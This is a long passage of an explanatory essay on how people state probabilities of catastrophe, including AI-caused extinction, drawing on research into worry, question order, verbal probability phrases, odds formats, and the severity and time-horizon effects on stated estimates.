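Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther (2000), in *Determinants of Priority for Risk Reduction*, found that probability judgments mattered a great deal, which seems at first to contradict all this. Their questionnaire drew replies from 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis, a professional body, and another 150 people without that expertise answered a similar one online. The questions covered how bad each risk was, how many people it affected, how likely it was to harm the respondent and others, how much the respondent worried about it, and how much priority individuals and government should give to acting on it.

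People who worried more wanted more action, and worry explained most of the differences in how much action respondents wanted. Worry depended largely on judged probability. Baron and colleagues found similar patterns when they compared the risks that a single person had rated. They also found that people worried more about risks they thought experts understood well, which is surprising because researchers often blame fear on unfamiliarity. They replicated the main findings with 91 more non-experts, 42 of whom they interviewed.

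These results suggest that a higher probability makes people worry, and worry makes them want something done. If so, the number could matter a good deal and still appear useless in the British cancer study. That study tested the numerical answers and the worry answers together, so its estimate for the numbers covers only their influence apart from worry, which would be nothing if probability affects intentions entirely through worry. Skin cancer shows this pattern: the link between perceived risk and sunscreen use disappears once the analysis includes worry.

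Baron and colleagues' results are also compatible with Sjöberg's, because probability can influence worry more than any other factor in a questionnaire and still leave most of the variation in worry unexplained. The respondents also answered different questions, since Baron's judged probabilities and Sjöberg's judged "risk".

The chain's direction is harder to establish, because each respondent in the first study answered a single questionnaire, which cannot show whether the worry or the probability came first. Torbjørn Rundmo used a survey of 1,450 Norwegians from 1996 to 1998 to test the opposite order, in which feelings come before the judgment of risk, and most of his models supported it. Of those feelings, worry and concern were the ones associated with judged risk. Of Ruth's three paths, Baron and colleagues' data fit the one in which expectation causes worry, and Rundmo's fit the one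 in which worry changes expectation. But both analyses rely on the same kind of evidence, so neither rules out the other.

### Changing the order of the questions

Changing which question people answer first can help a little in separating worry from judged probability. Meier and Song (2025), in *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*, assigned each of 1,352 American adults to one of four hazards: tornadoes, lead contamination, heatwaves or poor air quality. About half rated how severe the consequences would be and how worried and afraid they were, and then rated the probability. The others rated the probability first. All the ratings used five-point scales.

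Meier and Song expected that asking about severity and fear first would put people in an unpleasant frame of mind and raise their probability ratings, but those ratings averaged 3.07 in both groups. Question order did affect the ratings of severity and feeling, which averaged 3.29 when those questions came first and 2.98 when people had already considered the probability. People who have just considered how rarely tornadoes reach their town presumably find them a little less alarming.

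This supports the idea that judgments of probability shape worry, and is slight evidence against the reverse. But answering a question about fear is a mild experience and may not have made anyone more afraid. Johnson and Tversky did change people's estimates by having them read about a death. People also know roughly how often their own area has heatwaves, so their answers are firmer than any answer about extinction could be.

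The result suggests that if an AI survey asks Ruth for a probability before asking how worried she is, she may report less worry than if the questions came in the opposite order. In the study, a one-point difference in probability also went with a difference of 0.85 points in severity and feeling when the probability questions came second, and 1.01 points when they came first. Two polls could therefore disagree about how strongly worry and probability are linked because they asked their questions in a different order.

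### Extinction and AI

The research so far concerns illnesses, accidents and weather. The largest relevant experiments on AI, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

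Hoes and Gilardi first asked how likely people thought it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, which mixed several ideas together. After the first experiment, they decided that the answers might be combining likelihood with impact, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it occurred. Participants in the third experiment answered the two questions differently, rating existential risks as less likely than immediate ones but about equal in impact.

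The equal impact ratings are odd because one category includes catastrophes for all humanity. Perhaps people found it hard to rate such an outcome on the same ten-point scale as job losses. Whatever the reason, multiplying the two ratings to estimate how much people cared about extinction would produce a meaningless figure.

Reading the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such catastrophes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the question, the increase was 0.31, which was too small to be convincing once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of tests they had run. The headlines may have raised the ratings by frightening people or by telling them that AI might be dangerous. The second experiment also measured feelings toward AI, which might have helped distinguish these explanations, but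 Hoes and Gilardi report no results for that measure in the article.

*Beliefs about the end of humanity*, by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports five studies that asked 2,147 people in the United States and China about human extinction from any cause. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%. Participants thought that preventing extinction deserved far more resources than it gets, but saw it as one important issue among several. Asked how high the chance would have to be for prevention to become the highest priority, Americans gave a median answer of around 30%.

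A 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, yet people would wait for 30% before making it a priority. Some may not really believe their own 5%, and may have chosen it because it sounds suitably small. Others may believe it but think that governments can do little about extinction, or that people alive now have a stronger claim on help than people late in the century. The priority question doesn't measure worry, so we can't use it to tell which explanation is right. But the answers show that Americans can state a probability that implies an enormous expected loss without treating it as an emergency. Arguments did little to change their views about priority, which suggests that the gap is not just an arithmetic mistake.

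Public estimates for AI are harder to interpret. Shortly after the September resignation, Politico commissioned a poll of 2,064 American adults, described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In it, 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% "moderate". "Almost certain" can only describe a probability, but people could call a risk "significant" because it is fairly likely or because it is too terrible to ignore even if unlikely. The answers may therefore combine expectation with worry.

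The same poll found that 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue it. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk, at least 15% of all respondents saw such a risk but did not choose a pause. Some of them may have thought the benefits were worth the risk, or doubted that a pause would work. As with Coleman and colleagues' results, we cannot infer how probable people think a catastrophe is from the policy they support.

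A poll that asked the same people for a percentage and for their level of worry would be more informative, but only if the pollster published how many people gave each combination of answers. Suppose half of the respondents are very worried and a fifth think extinction is likely. Those totals would be the same whether everyone in that fifth was very worried or none of them were.

### A weak correlation can hide a large effect

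Even with the combined answers, worry could affect stated probabilities and still correlate only weakly with them. Suppose a population's calm estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe centre on 1%, with about two-thirds of people between 0.1% and 10%. Suppose also that people's worry is unrelated to these estimates but inflates the number they give to a pollster. Someone whose worry is one standard deviation above average, higher than that of 84% of the population, states double their calm estimate. Someone two standard deviations above average states four times theirs.

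Because the calm estimates vary so widely, the doubling is hard to see. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold difference counts as one unit, doubling a number adds 0.30. The correlation between worry and the logarithm of the stated probability is then

0.30 / √(1² + 0.30²) ≈ 0.29

Health researchers usually find almost exactly this figure. Many of the most worried people in this population would give the pollster numbers several times too high, but a survey would show only a weak correlation between worry and probability. A strong correlation would be no easier to interpret, because expectation can also cause worry.

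## What do "likely", "10%" and "1 in a million" convey?

To state a probability, people have to turn a vague sense of how likely something is into a phrase or a number. On Ruth's third path, worry turned her 2% into 10% at this step. But answers also vary at this step for reasons unrelated to worry, sometimes by much more than a factor of five.

### Phrases with a wide range of meanings

In March 1951, the CIA's Office of National Estimates concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped to run the office, took the phrase to mean a chance of about 65%. When he asked members of the board that oversaw the estimate, who had agreed on the wording, they gave figures from 20% to 80%, according to an account that Collins (2018) quotes in *How likely is “likely”?* Kent (1964) later used the sentence in *Words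 of Estimative Probability* to show how badly such phrases can mislead.

In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent proposed fixing the meaning of each phrase with a range of probabilities. "Probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" would mean 7%, give or take about 5. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought numbers gave a false impression of precision, and his scheme did not catch on. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone would count as "almost certainly not" on his chart, but the public did not take Hubinger's post that way.

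A survey inside the CIA found the same problem with other words. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reported that respondents generally agreed on what "probable" and its near equivalents meant, but disagreed a lot about other expressions. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a "fair chance" of success. General David Gray, who worked on the assessment, had meant odds of about three to one against success. According to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Gray came to believe that his imprecise language had contributed to the blunder.

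### Definitions that readers ignore

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has tried something close to Kent's remedy. In its reports, "virtually certain" means a probability above 99%, "likely" means above 66% and "very unlikely" means below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por, in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked volunteers what probabilities they thought sentences from the reports conveyed. Their answers often differed widely from the official definitions and depended partly on their views about climate change.

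David Budescu's group later ran a much larger version with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, found that laypeople generally read the phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of interpretations matched the panel's meaning, rising to 40% when people also saw the phrases' numerical definitions.

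Budescu (2016) still advised the panel to print a range beside each phrase, and to let its authors narrow the range where the data allowed, as in "Likely (65%–75%)". Printing ranges would help a little with AI risk too. If a researcher calls extinction "very unlikely" and means 1%, many listeners will take the phrase to mean well above 1%, even if they aren't afraid. They may also give it a higher probability because the outcome is so bad.

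### Possible or uncertain?

Two phrases can correspond to the same probability and still lead people to different decisions. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun called this property directionality. When they asked people to complete sentences, people gave reasons why the event might happen after phrases such as "it is possible", and reasons why it might not after phrases such as "it is uncertain".

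In a 1999 experiment, Teigen and Brun asked participants whether a friend with migraines should try a new treatment. About nine in ten recommended it when told there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only about a third did when told its helpfulness was "quite uncertain". People translate both phrases into probabilities of around 30%.

Someone who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 30% could therefore say either that there is some possibility of one or that it is quite uncertain whether one will happen. Both statements would be honest, but listeners would probably support stronger precautions after hearing the first. A worried speaker may well prefer the first for that reason, and listeners could then learn something about the speaker's worry from the wording that they couldn't learn from the number. But the choice also depends on the conversation, since a calm person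 would naturally say that a catastrophe is possible when replying to someone who has just called the risk zero.

### When 50% means "I don't know"

People use some numbers much as they use phrases, so asking for percentages may not avoid these problems. In surveys that ask for a probability from 0% to 100%, an unusually large share of people answer 50. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that many of them are thinking of the expression "fifty-fifty", which can mean "it could go either way" or "I have no idea". They found that 50s were more common when people had to supply a number themselves than when they marked a printed scale, as one would expect if some people who answered 50 did not mean a 50% probability.

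A few people who answer 50% because they have no idea can greatly distort an average. Suppose that 10% of respondents do this when asked about extinction, and everyone else says zero. The average will be 5%, although no respondent thinks the probability is 5% and perhaps none of them is worried about extinction.

Survey research has shown that people's percentages have predictive validity (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018). Older Americans who give themselves a low chance of living to 75, for example, tend to die sooner. But people know far more about their own health than about extinction, so their percentages for extinction may be less predictive.

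Answers at the bottom of the scale are also hard to interpret. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a 2018 online survey, 395 Americans typed the percentage chance that humanity would go extinct within 50 years. The median was 1%. Of the participants, 34% typed 0, 19% typed 1, and only 5% typed anything in between. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million but answers in whole percentages has to either call extinction impossible or overstate their estimate by a factor of 10,000.

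Participants were nevertheless quite sure of their answers, with a median confidence of 80 out of 100. A reader who commented on the survey suggested that many people may treat 1% as the lowest answer available and use it to mean "very unlikely". They could then be highly confident that extinction is very unlikely without having a particular number in mind.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Experts and superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy on short-run questions) estimated the chances of various disasters. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Williams, who wrote about the results with the institute, says the graduates were largely from Britain and the United States. Their median estimate for human extinction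 by 2100 was 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. Their median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

The institute questioned people from the same sample again, but this time it first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X" for each risk.

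| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In terms of expected deaths, the estimate for AI fell from 160 million to about 270.

The follow-up made at least two changes at once, so we can't tell which one mattered. One was the odds format. People usually see odds of "1 in X" for lotteries and freak accidents, and percentages for elections and rain, so each format may suggest a different range of answers. Another was the list of examples, which could have taught participants what a very small probability looks like or simply given them small numbers to copy. Participants were also answering questions they had answered before, and some may have taken this as a hint that their first answers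 were wrong.

Part of the fall seems to come from people copying the listed examples. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director described a further test in which the institute removed the least likely examples from the list. Several people then chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger thought they might be badly miscalibrated, or might only mean that the risk was very low.

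A better experiment would vary the format and the examples separately. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader proposed showing some people rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning, and showing others only fairly common events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for a die landing on five. If only the first group gave tiny estimates, the rare examples would explain them. Tiny estimates from only the second group would point to the odds format.

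Nothing in the survey suggests that the original 5% was mostly worry, or that the odds format removed it. The institute did not measure worry, and there is no obvious reason why a list that includes deaths by lightning should calm anyone. People who are unsure how to express small probabilities would show the same gap between formats for an event that frightens nobody. The institute could test this by asking in both formats how likely a random newborn is to become president, without giving the answer away. If people said 1% in one format and 1 in 10 million in the other, fear would not be needed to explain the extinction answers.

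The lower figures are not obviously closer to what people believe either. If the chance of extinction stayed at 1 in 15 million for every 78 years, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, while a typical mammal species lasts about a million. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, but they also have nuclear weapons. Few of the graduates would have defended the billion-year figure if asked about it.

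Most of them probably had no settled number in mind before they were asked, so worry could easily have affected their answers. But the gap doesn't measure how far fear inflates estimates, and it is unclear how much of it would remain among people who have thought about AI for years. As of 2024, the institute had not repeated the test with experts or superforecasters.

### What the answer options do

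Answers can also be unstable when the question stays the same. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg ran several surveys on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and presented four studies in *Social science as a lens on effective charity*. Participants chose the probability of extinction within 50 years from a list of 18 options, six of them below 1%. The median was 1% in one sample and 0.00001% (1 in 10 million) in another, although each sample had more than 200 people and got the same question.

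That is a 100,000-fold difference, but it needn't mean that the two groups thought very differently. The median is the middle answer. If just over half of a sample choose 1% or more, and nearly everyone else chooses one of the tiniest options, the median will be at least 1%, but it would drop to a tiny value if a few people moved from the first group to the second. Greenberg's means varied much less, from 11% to 18% across his surveys, because they depended mainly on the minority who gave very high answers. The share who put the chance at 50% or more also ranged from 11% to 18%.

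In other surveys, verbal labels have pushed the figures up. Randle and Eckersley (2015), in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, asked 2,073 people in four English-speaking countries how likely it was that humans would be "wiped out" in the next 100 years. They used the Juster scale, which consumer researchers developed to predict what people will buy. Its lower half looks like this:

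| Point on the scale | Verbal label | Probability beside it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No chance, almost no chance | 1 in 100 |
| 1 | Very slight possibility | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | Slight possibility | 2 in 10 |
| 3 | Some possibility | 3 in 10 |
| 4 | Fair possibility | 4 in 10 |
| 5 | Fairly good possibility | 5 in 10 |

Someone who thought extinction was a very slight possibility, and meant one in ten thousand, would naturally pick the second option and be counted as 10%. The average answer was 2.47, which Randle and Eckersley converted to a 25% chance. They thought the answers probably expressed a more general uncertainty and fear about the future, and didn't treat them as considered estimates.

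They may be right about some people, but the labels could have raised the average a good deal even if no one was afraid. The labels are a less convincing explanation for the 24% who put the chance at 50% or higher, since a person who considers extinction remote is unlikely to call it a "fairly good possibility". Some of that group may have meant "I don't know". In the 2018 survey, where people typed their own percentages, 13% answered 50% or more for the same period.

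Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has asked Americans about AI in both words and numbers. In April 2023 it used verbal labels, and most people called extinction by AI "not at all likely" or only slightly likely, while 22% considered it at least moderately likely within 50 years. In June it asked a new sample of 2,407 people for a percentage chance by 2100. It estimated that the median American would say 15% and the average answer would be 26%.

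The June figures look far more alarming, but the longer period explains some of the difference, and a person who says 15% may well think of it as "slightly likely". The answers were also so spread out that a headline could quote 1%, 15% or 26% from the same survey. The most common answer was around 1%, and 13% of people said there was no chance, while a long tail of high answers pulled up the average.

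In the June poll, 68% of people also said that they worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all in daily life. Since about half gave a probability of 15% or more, at least 18% of the population must have done so while worrying little or not at all. Active, everyday worry can't explain their answers, though a brief unpleasant reaction to the question still might.

A list of options can also suggest answers that people wouldn't have thought of themselves. In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked about 1,450 British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, and 9% mentioned AI. The year before, the polling company YouGov had given Britons a list of causes, and around 17% chose AI. Some people may not have considered AI until they saw it listed, and others may have been embarrassed to bring it up.

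### "At least 10%" and "meaningful risk"

When AI researchers talk to the public, no list of options shapes their answers, but listeners have to work out how they are using the scale. In September 2026 Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said in a video that there was at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction. He called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The same month Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said he now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

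| Statement | Rules out | Leaves open | What a listener may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: over 10% within a decade | 10% or less | Everything above 10% | A little over 10% |
| Nanda: at least a 10% chance | Less than 10% | 10% to 100%, and the period | About 10%, perhaps soon |
| Christiano: "meaningful risk" in the very near term | Zero, and anything too small to matter | Almost any other figure, and how soon | Perhaps 5%, perhaps 50% |
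| Huang: zero by 2030 | Any chance at all | What happens after 2030 | Too small to worry about |

Listeners usually take "at least 10%" to mean something near 10%, because they assume that a speaker who believed 90% would have said so. That reading may be too low. The phrase is literally compatible with 90%, and Nanda may have chosen a figure he could defend to a sceptical audience while his own best guess was much higher. The word "could" is also ambiguous. A 10% chance that AI could cause extinction might mean a 10% chance that it will, or a 10% chance that it will become powerful enough to do so.

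Nanda was judging the number against what is at stake when he called it "ridiculously high", since nobody would describe a 10% chance of rain that way. Karger recounts that when a journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause extinction, she said she had to be an optimist, and then suggested about 15%. Anyone who heard only "optimist" and "ridiculously high" would assume Khan considered extinction much less likely than Nanda did, but her number was higher than his minimum. It is hard to say whether she would have planned around it.

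"Meaningful risk" is even vaguer. A risk is meaningful if it is large enough to affect what people should do. For an irreversible loss of control, even 1% might be large enough, but Christiano could also have meant 30%. Like "significant" in the Politico poll, "meaningful" may describe the probability or the outcome. In Teigen and Brun's terms, it also directs attention towards the event. Loss of control isn't necessarily extinction, so a listener who treats his statement as support for Hubinger's 10% is assuming a number and an outcome that he did not give.

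If Huang's zero were a degree of belief, he would have to be willing to bet any amount against catastrophe for no return, which he presumably did not intend. He may have used zero as many people in the 2018 survey seem to have, to mean that the chance is too small to bother with. That could be one in a thousand or one in a billion.

### Can a round number be honest?

If a researcher's reasons can't distinguish 7% from 13%, "about 10%" is the most accurate thing to say, and "11.4%" would suggest knowledge that the researcher doesn't have. Kent's own scheme was just as coarse. Roundness is therefore not a good sign that the speaker made the figure up, though critics sometimes treat it as one. Nor does it show that the figure expresses worry, since a weather forecaster can round the chance of rain to the nearest 10% without fearing rain.

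Rounding of this kind also reduces accuracy only slightly. Under the scoring rule for forecasts, someone who expects q but states p adds (p − q)² to their average penalty, so a researcher who expects 8% and says 10% adds only 0.0004.

For very small probabilities, the same rule can be misleading. If someone thinks the probability of extinction is 0.001% and rounds it up to 1%, the rounding adds even less to the penalty, about 0.0001, but it raises the expected deaths from 80,000 to 80 million. So a listener can usually ignore the rounding when someone sincerely says 10%, but not when they sincerely say 1%.

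The listener still needs to know how coarsely the speaker rounds. The economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari suggested in 2010 that researchers infer this from the person's other answers. If someone answers every question in multiples of ten, their 10% could mean anything from 5% to 15%. If they think only in powers of ten (0.1%, 1%, 10% or near certainty), it could mean anything from about 3% to 30%. Most public statements about AI come with no other answers to compare, but an interviewer could easily ask whether 3% or 30% would also have seemed reasonable.

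## Do stated probabilities follow the severity of the outcome and the length of the period?

An interviewer who asks the same person for several probabilities can also check whether they are consistent with each other. This check is possible even for extinction, where nobody can compare a stated probability with the outcome.

Stated probabilities can follow both the severity of the outcome and the length of the period. AI cannot be more likely to kill all humans than to kill at least a billion, because killing everyone would include killing at least a billion. A disaster is at least as likely by 2126 as by 2036, because any disaster that happens by 2036 has also happened by 2126.

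Feelings follow neither rule. Extinction may frighten Ruth more than a billion deaths would, and extinction within ten years may frighten her about as much as extinction within a hundred. If people answer from their feelings, their probabilities could rise because the outcome is worse (a *severity effect*) or stay much the same when the period grows (*horizon insensitivity*). Both patterns can therefore look like signs of worry.

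### How much should the number rise?

The rule about time says only that the probability must not fall as the period grows. How far it should rise depends on when the danger comes. Suppose the risk is the same every year, and someone gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. They are giving humanity a 90% chance of surviving each decade, so its chance of surviving ten of them is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

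and they should put extinction within a century at about 65%. In the other direction, someone who says 10% for the century should say only about 1% for the decade.

But few people who worry about AI think the risk is constant. Many expect most of it to come with a single transition, when AI systems become more capable than the people who are supposed to control them. Suppose a researcher thinks this transition carries a 12% chance of extinction, is 85% likely to happen within ten years and is almost certain to happen within a hundred. The researcher should then say about 10% for the decade (0.85 × 12%) and about 12% for the century. These figures are coherent even though they are nearly the same.

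A colleague could accept the same 12% but think the transition equally likely to come in any of the next ten decades. That colleague should say 1.2% for the next decade and 12% for the century. Nearly equal figures for the two periods could therefore be right or wrong, depending on when the speaker expects the transition. Hubinger gave a figure for one decade only, so the corresponding figure for the century could be anything from just over 10% to near certainty.

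### "Slight chance" of a stomach upset or of cancer

Early evidence for a severity effect came from research on vague phrases for probability. In *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990), Elke Weber and Denis Hilton asked people what number a doctor had in mind when describing the chance of various medical conditions. According to *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, the doctor used the same phrases whether the condition was warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer.

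Most participants took a "slight chance" of a stomach upset to mean a higher probability than a "slight chance" of skin cancer, because stomach upsets are more common. But some participants considered themselves equally likely to get either, and they gave the higher number to skin cancer (Weber, 1994, *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*).

Fischer and Jungermann found the opposite in 1996, when participants gave lower numbers for more severe side effects of a drug. The researchers had told them how often such drugs usually cause each side effect, for instance headaches in 10 out of 1,000 cases, and then asked what "rarely" meant in the leaflet. Many participants may have repeated the figure they had just read.

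Even if severity reliably changed how people read probability phrases, that would not show that it changes what they believe. Bonnefon and Villejoubert pointed out in 2006 that speakers use words like "possibly" to soften bad news. A patient who takes a "possible" tumour to be more likely than a "possible" wart may assume the doctor is being tactful. People who hear a company executive call human extinction "possible" may likewise assume the executive is softening the news, even if they feel no fear themselves.

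Professionals also seem to overestimate the probability of severe events. Radiographers overestimated the probability of malignant tumours in one set of data from the 1970s, and weather forecasters have done the same with severe weather. But these events are also rare, and people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events. Extinction is both rare and severe, so it is hard to tell which property raises an estimate of its probability.

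### Poisoned apples

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, avoided these problems by using pictures. They showed people online a grid of 2,236 coloured cells, too many to count, each representing an apple tree. They then asked how likely a farmer's daughter was to pick a bad apple if she chose at random. Some participants read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous, others that they tasted sour. Everyone saw the same grids, so the correct answer was the same for both groups. People who had read about poison gave higher estimates.

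Harris's doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* (2009), gives the full account and includes two experiments missing from the published paper. In their scenario, a British bomber running out of fuel had to drop its bomb over a river that ran through either a crowded city or empty fields. Participants looked at a map and estimated the chance that the bomb would miss the river and explode. Their estimates were no higher for the city than for the fields.

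Harris suspected that the difference depended on whether anyone could still prevent the harm. The farmer could keep his daughter out of the orchard, but nobody could do anything about the bomb. Two further experiments directly varied whether the harm could be prevented.

| Story | What differed between groups | People analysed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | Fatal or sour apples | 73 | Higher estimates for fatal apples |
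| Orchard, repeated | Fatal or sour apples | 100 | Higher for fatal apples |
| Orchard, new colours and proportions | Fatal or sour apples | 227 | Higher for fatal apples |
| Bomber | City or fields | 61 | No difference |
| Bomber, with a grid over the map | City or fields | 110 | No difference |
| Orchard, fatal apples only | Farmer has run out of options, or is deciding whether to build a fence | 192 | Higher when he is deciding |
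| Debris from air force training | Town or wasteland, and whether the air force has a choice of site | 205 | Higher for the town only when it has a choice |

The effects were small. The statistics in the thesis imply that the threat of poison raised estimates by about three to five percentage points on average. Three points hardly matter when the true figure is 50%, but they would quadruple an estimate of 1%. The experiments can't show whether threat raises very low estimates by that much, because participants answered in steps of five points and could not have answered 1%.

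The evidence about control is also weaker than it appears in the table. In the debris experiment, Harris's planned comparisons came out as predicted, but the usual test of whether severity mattered more when the air force had a choice was not statistically significant.

### Shading towards the cheaper mistake

Harris and colleagues explain the pattern without appealing to fear. When people are unsure of a probability, they may adjust their estimate in the direction where a mistake would do less harm. If the farmer underestimates the danger, he may leave the orchard open and lose his daughter. If he overestimates it, he builds a fence he didn't need. When nobody can act on the estimate, neither mistake does any harm, so there is no reason to adjust it.

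Weber had set out this idea in 1994 and illustrated it with an experiment on used cars, in which participants had little to fear. Michael Birnbaum and Steven Stegner gave participants several estimates of a car's value and asked for its "true" price. Participants advising the buyer gave more weight to low estimates, and those advising the seller gave more weight to high ones. In Weber's worked example, a mechanic values an old Volvo at $2,300 and an uncle values it at $1,800. Someone who trusts the mechanic more might settle on $2,150 as a neutral figure, but say $2,025 as a buyer and $2,275 as a seller.

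The same reasoning applies to a probability. Suppose an adviser thinks the right figure for some disaster could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, with no part of that range more plausible than another. The neutral estimate is 5%. Now suppose that each point of underestimation costs four times as much as each point of overestimation. The estimate with the lowest expected cost is then four-fifths of the way up the range:

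10% × 4 / (4 + 1) = 8%

An adviser who was certain that the right figure was 5% would have no reason to shade it, however bad the disaster. Advisers have reason to shade an estimate only when they are uncertain and an error in one direction would do more harm than an error in the other. For AI extinction, both the uncertainty and the difference in harm are large.

Ruth could have moved from 2% towards 10% in this way while feeling calm, much as an engineer adds a safety margin to a bridge. The result would look the same as her third path, in which worry raises only the number she reports, and it would mislead an official in the same way. The official multiplies her probability by the number of deaths, but she has already raised the probability because of those deaths, so the official counts them twice.

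People can also shade their estimates downward. Weber noted that overestimating a probability sometimes does more harm than underestimating it. That might be the case for a researcher who thinks a false alarm about AI would delay new medicines or ruin the credibility of later warnings. Such a person could privately think the probability is 5% and say 2%.

### Is there any fear in it?

Harris argues that fear cannot explain the orchard results. People usually feel more fear when they have less control, so a fear effect should have been strongest when the farmer had run out of options, but the estimates showed the opposite. The argument is reasonable but limited, because the participants did not rate their fear, and a short story about an invented farmer probably frightened very few of them. Asking them to advise on a fence may also have made the danger easier to picture. The experiments show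 that severity can raise an estimate with little or no fear, but they do not show what happens when people are afraid for their own children.

The two explanations can also overlap. Weber suggests that when people consider what a vague probability might be, they imagine more high values than low ones "out of fear of the negative consequences" of underestimating it. In that case, the worse consequences of underestimating would lead people to shade their estimates upward by making them afraid.

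Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, gave feeling a larger role. He argued that having a stake in an outcome makes people keyed up, and that they mistake this arousal for a sign that the outcome is likely. This resembles Schwarz and Clore's idea that people use their mood as information, but it makes the unusual prediction that hope raises estimates of good outcomes just as dread raises estimates of bad ones. Vosgerau reported four supporting studies, including one with football fans.

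If he were right, the same excitement about AI could inflate a person's probabilities of both extinction and a golden age. But the only replication attempt listed in FORRT's *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, by de Molière and Harris in 2016, failed to reproduce the results and found that the combined evidence favoured no effect. Harris's thesis also describes four experiments in which good outcomes did not raise people's estimates.

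Those null results fit the shading account better than Vosgerau's. The fit is imperfect because Weber had expected people to overestimate good outcomes too, since someone who underrates a good chance may fail to pursue it. *Interdependence of utility and probability estimates*, a later thesis at University College London, again concluded that severity affects probability estimates because overestimating and underestimating have unequal consequences. So the best-supported explanation of the severity effect does not require worry, and a high stated probability of a terrible outcome is weak evidence of worry.

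### Fifty, one hundred and five hundred years

In the 2018 survey *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, 395 Americans typed their own percentages for the chance of extinction within 50, 100 and 500 years.

| Period | Median | Median if the 50-year risk stayed constant | Mean | Share who gave 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1% | 1% | 8% | 6% |
| 100 years | 5% | 2% | 16% | 13% |
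| 500 years | 20% | 10% | 29% | 30% |

The median probabilities rise with the length of the period, and faster than they would if the risk were constant. They imply that the second half-century is about four times as dangerous as the first. Some participants may believe that, perhaps because they expect climate change or new weapons to make the world more dangerous. Others may have had no view about the second half-century and picked a larger round number because the period was longer.

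A constant risk of 8% per 50 years would reach 57% after 500 years, but the mean answer was only 29%. When people disagree widely, their mean should rise more slowly than a constant risk with the same starting value would, so this gap doesn't show that participants neglected the extra centuries. Suppose one person in ten gives 80% for the first 50 years and everyone else gives zero for any period. The mean starts at 8% and can never rise above 10%, although nobody has contradicted themselves.

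The design also made it easy for participants to look consistent. Each person answered all three questions, in random order, and someone who has just typed 5% for 100 years will naturally type more for 500. Readers who commented on the survey suggested comparing only each participant's first answer, which they gave before seeing another period. The published results do not include that comparison. If the first answers barely differed between periods, the rising medians would show only that people can put three periods in order.

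### The fall of a regime within three or six months

In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe a test with a less frightening event. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had predicted that forecasters would pay too little attention to the period a question covers. Barbara Mellers, who ran a large forecasting project with Tetlock, tested this with questions such as whether Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would fall.

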